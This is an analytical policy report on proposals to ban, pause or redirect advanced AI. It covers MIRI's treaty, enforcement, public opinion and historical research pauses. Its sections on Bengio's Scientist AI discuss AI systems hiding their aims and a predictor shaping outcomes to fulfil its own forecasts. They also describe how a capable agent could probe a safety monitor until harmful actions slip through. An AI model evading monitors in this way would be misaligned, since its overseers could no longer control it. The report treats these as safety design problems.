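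Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 or more H100 chips, though clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and they employ many people who might report a violation. AI users would also have less reason to use a black market than drug users do, because they could still use existing AI.

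But governments have a stronger motive to cheat than drug dealers do. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority could spend many billions on a secret project. China is also developing its own chip industry, which would weaken any control that relied on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

Another difficulty is that no ban can recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are only months behind the frontier. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's main limit and had released many of them openly. The treaty would leave these models in use and is meant only to stop people from training them much further. The later a ban starts, the more capable the models already released will be.

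Scher and colleagues wrote their draft when AI did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial share of AI research, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Monitoring use is much harder, because a data centre improving algorithms may look like one answering customers' questions. Frontier companies are now close to automating AI research, so a ban that began today would probably need this more intrusive monitoring from the start.

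### Pauses that become permanent

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended. According to *Pause For Thought*, he cited bans on above-ground nuclear tests and on some genetic engineering that were meant to be temporary but became permanent. He also cited regulators who became so strict that companies almost stopped building nuclear plants.

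Barnett thinks AI is especially likely to follow this pattern. If people fear that a system may be hiding its aims, no test will convince them that it is safe, so a pause that lasts until someone proves safety could go on for decades. It might then collapse, with developers rushing to use the computing power built up during the pause, or survive only through increasingly harsh international pressure. Barnett would consider a licensing system instead.

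Supporters of a ban accept that it could last for decades, but they do not ask for proof of safety before lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. But a government that wanted to keep the ban could always say that experts did not yet agree.

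Supporters can also point out that governments can lift a ban that has lasted too long, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good argument if the world would be fairly safe without superintelligence. It is weaker for someone like Scott Alexander, who expects a century without advanced AI to end badly. He also doubted that a ban would be permanent. In 2023 he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting tool, and they delayed transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. As a counterexample, he noted that California has stopped most house building without a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible.

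### The risk of oppressive enforcement

Nora Belrose thought an effective ban would require some degree of global tyranny. This could happen under the numbers in MIRI's draft treaty. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, officials would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate to stay as safe. After four years the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one, roughly the power of a high-end gaming card. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally wrong. They want to restrict research partly to avoid this, so that the treaty would intrude on a fairly small number of researchers instead of everyone who owns a computer.

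Alexander thinks fears of a world dictatorship are silly. He argues that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or keep them, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. David Manheim added that no arms treaty has yet led to global tyranny. If Alexander is right, though, the public resistance that would prevent tyranny would also end the ban as soon as laptops became powerful enough to need restricting.

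Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control superintelligence. This reply assumes that such a small group could control it, which MIRI doubts. It should appeal more to people who are hopeful about alignment and worried about concentrated power. But they may also worry that the treaty would give the American and Chinese governments a veto over AI development everywhere else.

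### Lost medical and economic benefits

If we again assume that advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, a twenty-year ban would lead to 600 million deaths, far more than the one-year delay considered earlier. That is about 7.5 per cent of the people now alive, so a ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points to save more lives than were lost because of it. Someone who puts that chance at 90 per cent may think this likely, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent would have to reject the ban even if it removed the danger completely.

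The treaty would still allow some of the benefits. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop specialised systems for medicine and science. If these delivered half of the gains, the ban would need to reduce the risk by only 3.75 percentage points, and the person who put the risk at 5 per cent might accept it. But many of AI's recent successes in science and mathematics have come from general-purpose models, whose development the treaty would freeze. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

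### The lawsuit in California

Four nonprofit groups have asked a court to stop five companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, which Congress has not done. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

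*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. The groups complain that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This complaint directly challenges the first premise of the harm-reduction argument.

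Even if the groups won, the order would bind only those five companies. Developers in China could continue, and so could other American companies, including less careful ones. The case could still force executives to explain under oath why they are building something they describe as so dangerous. But it could also make them less willing to discuss the risks publicly, since opponents can use their statements in court.

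### Political feasibility and public opinion

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist. They proposed building up to it in stages, starting with modest steps such as a hotline between the American and Chinese governments, which the White House has since moved to set up. But President Trump has resisted calls for much more government oversight, and Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November and say they want to regulate AI, but few have called for a ban. No large country has offered to join a ban.

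Public opinion is more favourable. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that most American voters supported a bill that includes both a pause and a ban. The Future of Life Institute also publicised a poll when it launched the Statement. According to a comment quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. This poll deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for a ban and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with.

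More recently, pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". A month earlier, half of the voters in a poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had said AI was moving too fast.

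These answers do not show that most Americans want a ban, because people who think AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down. The AP-NORC poll suggests that fear of China is a weaker obstacle than politicians assume. About 80 per cent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Support for a ban could still fall once voters heard about the inspections, limits on research and possible military strikes that a worldwide ban might require.

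## The case for switching to a different kind of AI

A ban like MIRI's would restrict almost every route to superintelligence, but many of the arguments that AI is unsafe are about one route, in which systems are trained to imitate human text and rewarded for success. If that training gives current systems unwanted aims, a different kind of training might not. Researchers who believe this want money and people to move to designs that are easier to make safe.

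Developing an alternative can be worthwhile even if the current architecture might be made safe. Suppose companies have a 60 per cent chance of making the current architecture safe in time, and an alternative has a 10 per cent chance of working. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 64 per cent. Those four extra percentage points would be a large gain from a project that costs a tiny share of the industry's budget. The gain would be smaller if both approaches would fail for the same reason, such as lack of time.

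Yoshua Bengio makes a similar argument in an interview recorded in April 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast. He grants that nobody can be certain the companies' present methods will fail. But he considers even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable, and thinks putting all the money into one approach would be foolish.

### How Scientist AI would learn

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and Mindermann, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It could check the actions of other AI systems and help researchers build more capable AI safely. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into the ability to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They want to limit the first two while increasing the third.

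Bengio would keep the kinds of neural network that companies use now and most of their training techniques, but he would change what the network learns to do and how developers present the data. His proposal, Scientist AI, counts as a switch because this report uses "current architecture" to include the training method.

Developers would start with roughly the same text as they do today, but a program would label almost everything people have written as a "communication act", noting who wrote it, when and where. It would label only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results as facts. If many web pages say the Earth is flat, the system learns only that people wrote this. It then has to find the best explanation, which might be that a group of people share a false belief.

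The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. The Predictor is meant to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of theories, favouring simple ones, and giving more weight to those that explain the data well.

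Whenever the Predictor trains on someone's claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can therefore ask it what is true instead of what a person would say. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

A system that only predicts could still have a reason to influence events. LawZero compares it to a Brazil player who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero calls this rule consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the rule only forbids training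 it to bring about particular effects.

### Estimating the probability of harm

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to check whether doing so would be dangerous. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that telling the user this would lead to a harm its designers want to prevent, so the system withholds the answer.

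Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the exact rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a theory paper published in July. If p₁ is the probability of harm when the system releases the answer and p₀ the probability when it withholds it, the increase in risk is

Δ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. If the probability of harm from the toxin were 1 per cent without the answer, Δ would be about 3.7, far above a threshold of, say, 0.1. With that threshold, the system would also withhold an answer that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million, because Δ would be 6.9 even though the absolute increase is tiny.

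The same check can apply to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and a separate software layer permits the installation only if the forecasts meet safety thresholds that people set in advance.

Small risks can still add up. If each of 100 answers has a Δ of 0.09, all of them pass a threshold of 0.1. But if their effects combine, the odds of harm rise about 8,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into nearly 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also set a limit for everything the system releases. Checking each answer does not guarantee that the system stays within this limit, so they have to assume that an ideal Predictor would.

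### What Bengio and colleagues have proved

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would exceed the overall limit even with the check in place:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, when all possible Predictors are grouped by the size of their training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. But if R were one in a thousand, the same C would give a limit of 1, which rules out nothing.

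The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the result depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm, and that R is small because a serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

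They offer this number only as an illustration, and the doubtful assumption is that the mistakes are independent, since a single flaw could cause all of them. If one Predictor in a million consistently underestimated psychological harm, and this was enough to let the chatbot do its damage, R would be at least roughly one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

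| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal Predictor has no preference between futures that are equally likely at the outset | Proved | The mathematical model of the world and the data |
| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | Limit proved, but its size is unknown | Small values of R and C |
| With enough computation, the Predictor becomes safe to use with its check | Follows from the assumptions | The Predictor approaches the ideal one, which is itself safe with the check |
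| An agent built from the Predictor is safe | Bengio's claim, which the July paper leaves to future work | A further proof |

The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse, hostile prompts, or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that labels the data, but do not supply a finished program.

Another gap is that the network may contain knowledge it does not express in words. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The July paper says that the design only partly solves the problem, but that the safety argument does not need a full solution.

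### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Customers want AI that can do jobs, and a Predictor only answers questions. In the April interview, Bengio said he had been working on an agent with the same kind of guarantees. Software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely a proposed action is to both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, and would choose what to do based on those estimates.

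A capable agent may find the cases that the safety check gets wrong. If the check passes one in 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that proposes 10,000 different harmful actions has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learned from its rejections could have a much higher chance.

Bengio has two answers. First, the system would estimate how far it can trust each of its own predictions and reject actions for which its prediction is unreliable. Second, developers would train the agent and the check together, as one network answering different kinds of questions, so that the agent never learns to exploit the check's weak spots. He concedes that this would not work against an agent someone else had trained to defeat the check, a case he calls "hopeless".

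He says the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that is too difficult for a network with random weights. That would be a very strong guarantee, but he described it in an interview. The July paper contains no proofs about agents, and for now only the Predictor has a published safety argument.

### Mathematically verified limits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposes another approach. Developers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system can affect, along with a precise statement of what must never happen there. The system would have to supply a proof that its plan complies, and a simpler program would check the proof. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the system is designed to be checked.

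An electricity grid is a good candidate because engineers understand the physics and can state the safe range of voltages. But the proof is only as reliable as the model, and would not cover an event that the engineers left out of it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. As general-purpose models became better at producing proofs, the programme shifted its emphasis from training specialised AI to the mathematical tools for writing and checking specifications. The approach could soon be useful for software and well-understood machines, but nobody has extended it to an agent that works freely among people.

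Bengio now doubts that it can be extended that far. He told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society. Designers of Scientist AI would instead describe harm in ordinary language, which gives up the certainty of a proof. If a description had several meanings, the Predictor would take all of them into account, which should make it more cautious.

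### Narrow tools

Developers could also stop building general-purpose agents and make tools that each do one job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a successful example. It cannot write software, persuade people or plan a cyberattack, so its developers do not need to solve alignment in general to use it safely. People can still misuse such a tool, for instance to design a toxin.

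Narrow tools are the most mature of the alternatives, but users would give up the most by switching to them. A company that can buy one agent to do many office jobs is unlikely to choose a hundred separate tools. Narrow tools reduce the risk of losing control only if they replace general systems, and without a rule against general systems, people would probably use both.

### LawZero's money

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A Gates Foundation grant later took the total above $35 million, The Logic reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that by February 2026 LawZero was seeking money to grow to more than 200 staff.

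On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars (more than 200 million US dollars). The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). In an October letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) said LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

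LawZero can afford to train and test small models, but Bengio says that a full Scientist AI agent would probably need about as much computing power as the best current models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. The Canadian and German governments' whole commitment would have paid for about ten days of that, and frontier companies now spend far more. Anthropic's deals for computing power, worth $500 billion, are about 2,500 times the two governments' commitment.

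### Whether it would be safe in practice

Critics argue that Bengio's approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper (80000_Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). For example, the Predictor must model people's fears, lies and ambitions to explain what they write. Bengio expects the labels to keep it from adopting these as its own. The July paper treats this partly as an assumption to test in experiments.

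Predicting harm is also difficult. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) used recorded agent tasks to study systems that predict, from what has happened so far and a proposed action, which later steps will break a safety rule. As its title says, such systems do not always help. The study did not test Scientist AI, so it is not evidence about honesty by design. But an honest Predictor could still fail to foresee harm that appears many steps later.

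Bengio replies that an early version does not have to be perfect to be useful. A company that uses one of its own models as a monitor has to trust a system trained the same way as the model it monitors. An independent Predictor would be less likely to share the monitored model's hidden aims.

It is less clear how capable that monitor must be. Bengio says that a Predictor used only for checking needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. He also criticises today's small monitors, arguing that a more intelligent agent could find a loophole in them. Both claims could be true if predicting harm is much easier than causing it, but LawZero would have to show this by experiment.

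### Competition from less safe systems

Frontier companies will not wait for Scientist AI. Bengio thinks they take excessive risks because they don't know how to be both competitive and safe. If he could show them a method that achieved both, he says, they would benefit commercially from using it, and governments could more easily regulate the companies that refused.

Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than competing systems, because a system that learns causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that companies would already be investing in the idea if that were so. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems. The first explanation grows weaker with time, since the mathematics has been public since July,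 but the second could remain true for as long as the competition lasts.

Even a perfect Scientist AI would not stop someone else from building a dangerous system. Bengio accepts this and adds that a malicious owner could remove a Scientist AI's safety check. He now thinks it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power than that people will lose control of it by accident. He proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, promise not to use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. Switching would make such a treaty easier to accept, since countries could give up dangerous systems without giving up powerful AI, but they would still have to detect cheating.

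### Why switching usually needs a slowdown

Suppose LawZero and its partners need three years to get from small models to an agent that can compete at the frontier, and dangerous systems of the current kind are two years away. The alternative would then arrive a year late even if the whole theory were right. The cap on computing power that the AI Futures Project modelled might gain just enough time.

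In case there is less time, Bengio plans for LawZero to release a rough Predictor early, without the full guarantees, for companies to add to their existing monitors. He hopes this would reduce the risk enough to allow more time to develop the agent. But it might increase the risk if companies treated the extra check as a reason to release more dangerous models.

A badly planned slowdown could also delay the safer design. Larsen and Dean's limit would restrict the training of a very capable Predictor, and MIRI's treaty would forbid a full-scale one unless officials made an exception. A government that slowed AI development to make a switch possible would therefore have to exempt safer designs, and would need inspectors who could tell a real Scientist AI from a current model that a company had relabelled.

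A switch could happen without a slowdown if the new design were as capable as the old one, cost no more and arrived soon. Companies would then adopt it out of self-interest. LawZero plans to look for early evidence of this in two ways. It will adapt existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. This approach is quick but loses the mathematical guarantees. It will also train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.

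A convincing result would need to cover several sizes of model, because a method that works on small models may fall behind on large ones. At each size, the new models should match ordinary ones on useful tasks and give more accurate probabilities on questions where people often lie or repeat mistakes. They should also catch harmful actions by agents trying to get past them, without blocking much legitimate work. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, a check that wrongly stops 1 per cent of them interrupts it ten times a day, and many customers would turn it off. A frontier company would have good reason to pay for a full-scale version if the new models matched ordinary ones at every size, but if they fell further behind as they grew, companies would probably switch only if governments made them.

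## Whether restrictions drive out the safety-minded

If governments restrict AI research, the researchers who already worry about the technology are the most likely to stop, while those who don't are the most likely to look for a way round the rules. This selection effect could leave AI development to the least careful people in the field.

Nora Belrose made this argument in the 2023 debate about pausing AI, when she predicted that illegal labs would appear and that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to foreign labs. According to *Pause For Thought*, she expected the illegal labs to train their models remotely, on hardware in countries that had not paused. She thought governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they could, and would care less about safety than the governments that had paused. Companies that stayed would look for loopholes,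 for example by building a model too small to count as a frontier model but more efficient than the models the rule was meant to cover.

Belrose was describing a pause in only some countries, because she thought a worldwide one was very unlikely. She objected to a worldwide pause because she thought enforcing it would require some degree of global tyranny. Her argument about careless researchers therefore applies much better to restrictions in some countries than to worldwide ones.

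### Four kinds of restriction

Restrictions on research differ in whom they bind.

- In a voluntary boycott, researchers refuse to do certain work, and nobody can make the others join them.
- A ban in one country binds everyone there and no one elsewhere.
- A worldwide ban binds everyone, although some people may still break it.
- Costly rules, such as security checks and long reviews, allow research to continue. Large companies can afford to comply, but small academic groups may give up.

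Suppose 100 researchers work on dangerous AI. Thirty are careful, and each adds 1 unit of hazard. The other 70 are careless, and each adds 3. The total hazard is 30 + 210 = 240.

In a boycott, 80 per cent of the careful researchers might stop, but only 5 per cent of the careless ones. On average, this would leave 6 careful researchers and 66.5 careless ones, reducing the careful share from 30 to 8 per cent. The total hazard would still fall, to 205.5, because even the careful researchers were adding to it.

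Suppose a worldwide ban stops 97 per cent of the careful researchers and 85 per cent of the careless ones. Careful researchers again make up 8 per cent of those who remain, but the total hazard is only 32.4.

The table adds the other two cases. Under the ban in one country, half of each group works in that country. All the careful researchers there stop, while 20 of the 35 careless ones there carry on abroad or in secret. Under the costly rules, half of the careful researchers work in small groups that give up, and nobody else stops.

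| Restriction | Careful researchers left | Careless researchers left | Careful share | Total hazard | Hazard per careless researcher that would bring the total back to 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% | 240 | 3 |
| Voluntary boycott | 6 | 66.5 | 8% | 205.5 | 3.5 |
| Ban in one country | 15 | 55 | 21% | 180 | 4.1 |
| Worldwide ban, widely obeyed | 0.9 | 10.5 | 8% | 32.4 | 22.8 |
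| Costly rules | 15 | 70 | 18% | 225 | 3.2 |

### Why the argument needs a safety spillover

Careful researchers may make careless ones less dangerous by publishing safety methods, objecting to reckless plans and setting an example. The last column of the table matters because a restriction that removes careful researchers may also remove this safety spillover. The total hazard would return to 240 if each careless researcher became about 17 per cent more dangerous after the boycott, or more than seven times as dangerous after the worldwide ban.

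A spillover of 17 per cent is plausible, since other companies copied Anthropic's written safety policy and some now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. It is much less plausible that people become seven times as dangerous because their careful colleagues have left. Belrose's argument is therefore a serious objection to a boycott but a weak objection to a ban that most people obey.

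A boycott could also increase the hazard if companies replaced the researchers who left. Twelve new careless researchers would add 36 units of hazard, slightly more than the 34.5 that the boycott removed. Under the worldwide ban, it would take 70 new researchers to have the same effect, and hiring them would be illegal.

Careless developers also use careful researchers' ideas for making AI more capable, such as training from human feedback. If careful researchers stopped publishing such work, careless developers might progress more slowly. Someone who stops building AI can still work on safety, though Belrose doubts that safety research gets far without new models to study.

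Adding up hazards in this way assumes that less research means less danger. That is reasonable for accidents and misuse, since every project is another chance for something to go wrong. But if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, it matters more who builds it, and if 92 per cent of researchers are careless, careless researchers will probably build it first. The boycott then looks worse, because it greatly lowers the chance that careful researchers get there first and delays the result only a little. The worldwide ban lowers that chance just as much, but with about 11 of the 100 researchers still working, the work might take nine times as long. Whether the delay makes up for the lower chance depends on what people do with the extra time.

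### Scientists who stopped voluntarily

Biologists carried out the most successful voluntary pause in 1974. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, and some feared that they might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop some experiments until scientists had assessed the hazards. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that these were only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those with animal tumour viruses. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

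In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in July 1976, with precautions that increased with the risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

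Berg's moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments didn't leave the field to careless researchers, because those researchers stopped too. The NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who refused. Stopping also required little sacrifice, since the pause was short and narrow and nobody was yet making much money from recombinant DNA. An AI researcher who stops today gives up a very large salary, and their employer loses ground to its competitors.

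Influenza researchers paused some of their own work in January 2012, after two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. The lead researchers on both experiments signed. The pause therefore included the people whose work had caused the alarm, whereas a boycott by worried AI researchers would mostly remove people who were already careful.

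He Jiankui's experiment shows how voluntary restraint can fail. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety problems were resolved and society broadly agreed to it. Most scientists complied. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

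Here a careless scientist went ahead while careful ones held back, as Belrose's argument predicts. But the careful scientists probably could not have prevented this by editing embryos themselves. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and some advised him against them, but he ignored the advice. His case is evidence that one person can defy a field and that a safety spillover doesn't reach everyone.

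### Limits in one country

The best measurements of a national restriction's effects come from American policy on embryonic stem cells. From August 2001, the federal government funded research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with other money. President Obama ended the policy in March 2009.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, traced the papers that cited 16 early stem cell studies and compared them with papers on RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy did not touch. They estimate that American follow-on research was 35 to 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have expected. Relative to the rest of the world, the American shortfall narrowed from 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 to 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and in 2007 there was no statistically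 clear gap.

Scientists recovered by finding other funding and partners. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 private donors had given it about $50 million. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average and then recovered almost completely, while at other institutions it fell by 46 per cent and recovered only in part. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

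A later study of the whole decade, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), counted 1,847 papers up to 2010 and found that the restrictions had no significant effect on the number of American papers. American scientists had written 34 per cent of the total, about the same as their share of papers in comparable fields. Within the country, research became concentrated in states that funded it themselves, especially California and Massachusetts.

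Vakili and colleagues found that countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan, where law or strong cultural norms constrained the research itself, produced 11 per cent of embryonic stem cell papers but 25 to 28 per cent of papers in the comparison fields. Constraining the research was associated with a much lower share of papers than limiting one source of funding. Some of the work probably went elsewhere, since interviewees in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as an opportunity. But one country's share of the world's papers rises when another's falls, so the figures do not show how much research moved and how much never happened.

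Belrose correctly expected work to continue under other funders and in other countries. The studies did not measure whether the scientists who carried on were less careful. Many of these scientists worked at Harvard and similar universities, which kept the privately funded work strictly separate from federal projects to comply with the policy.

The United States also paused federal money for some gain-of-function research after accidents at government laboratories. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It lasted from 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017, according to the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects,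 10 of which later received exemptions.

Shea (2014) warned Congress in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* that researchers might leave the field and that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions. The NZ Herald reported that Troy Sutton, a virologist whose bird flu studies had just passed several layers of government review, considered leaving academic research. He is the kind of person the selection argument is about, because he had followed the rules, but his case does not show how many researchers left.

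The pause did not apply to private or foreign funding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers with American affiliations contributed to only about half of the papers it identified between 2000 and mid-2022 on giving microbes new abilities or removing existing ones. Still, the pause had some effect abroad. Ron Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands and had led one of the ferret experiments, had to put approved bird flu studies on hold and was waiting to resubmit them when the pause ended. A country that supplies money or equipment to foreign laboratories can slow them down too, and the United States supplies most of the world's AI developers with chip designs.

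### Rules that small groups cannot afford

Burdensome rules can drive out careful people without stopping anyone dangerous. In the invented example, the total hazard fell by only 15, a reduction that would be cancelled if the careless researchers became just 7 per cent more dangerous. Academics do much of the independent testing of AI systems, so losing them could easily make the careless researchers that much more dangerous.

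After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened security rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The review *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues of research costs before and after 2002.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
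| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules did not cover | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose because the government spent much more. The number of papers per dollar fell, but the rules cannot explain the whole fall, since it also happened for a microbe they did not cover. Still, if each paper costs several times as much as before, a laboratory with one small grant will struggle to stay in the field.

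Delays can drive people out as well. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax records to follow the staff of laboratories that depended on a single large NIH grant. When the money stopped for more than 30 days, staff became 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent, more likely to end up without a US job. A long safety review could have the same effect on a small AI group that cannot pay its staff while it waits.

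New American rules on pathogen research have revived these worries. In the summer of 2026 the White House barred federal money for seven kinds of dangerous research and told scientists to identify any other work that might cause serious harm. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could cause confusion. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so a cautious scientist may avoid even permitted work. Private laboratories can continue unless Congress passes a law.

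Rules that rely on scientists to report themselves favour the less scrupulous. Epstein found that the US health department had reviewed only four projects in seven years under the system that replaced the 2014 pause. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might produce the pathogens the system covers. Either many of them misunderstood the definition of these pathogens, or most of this research was not being reviewed.

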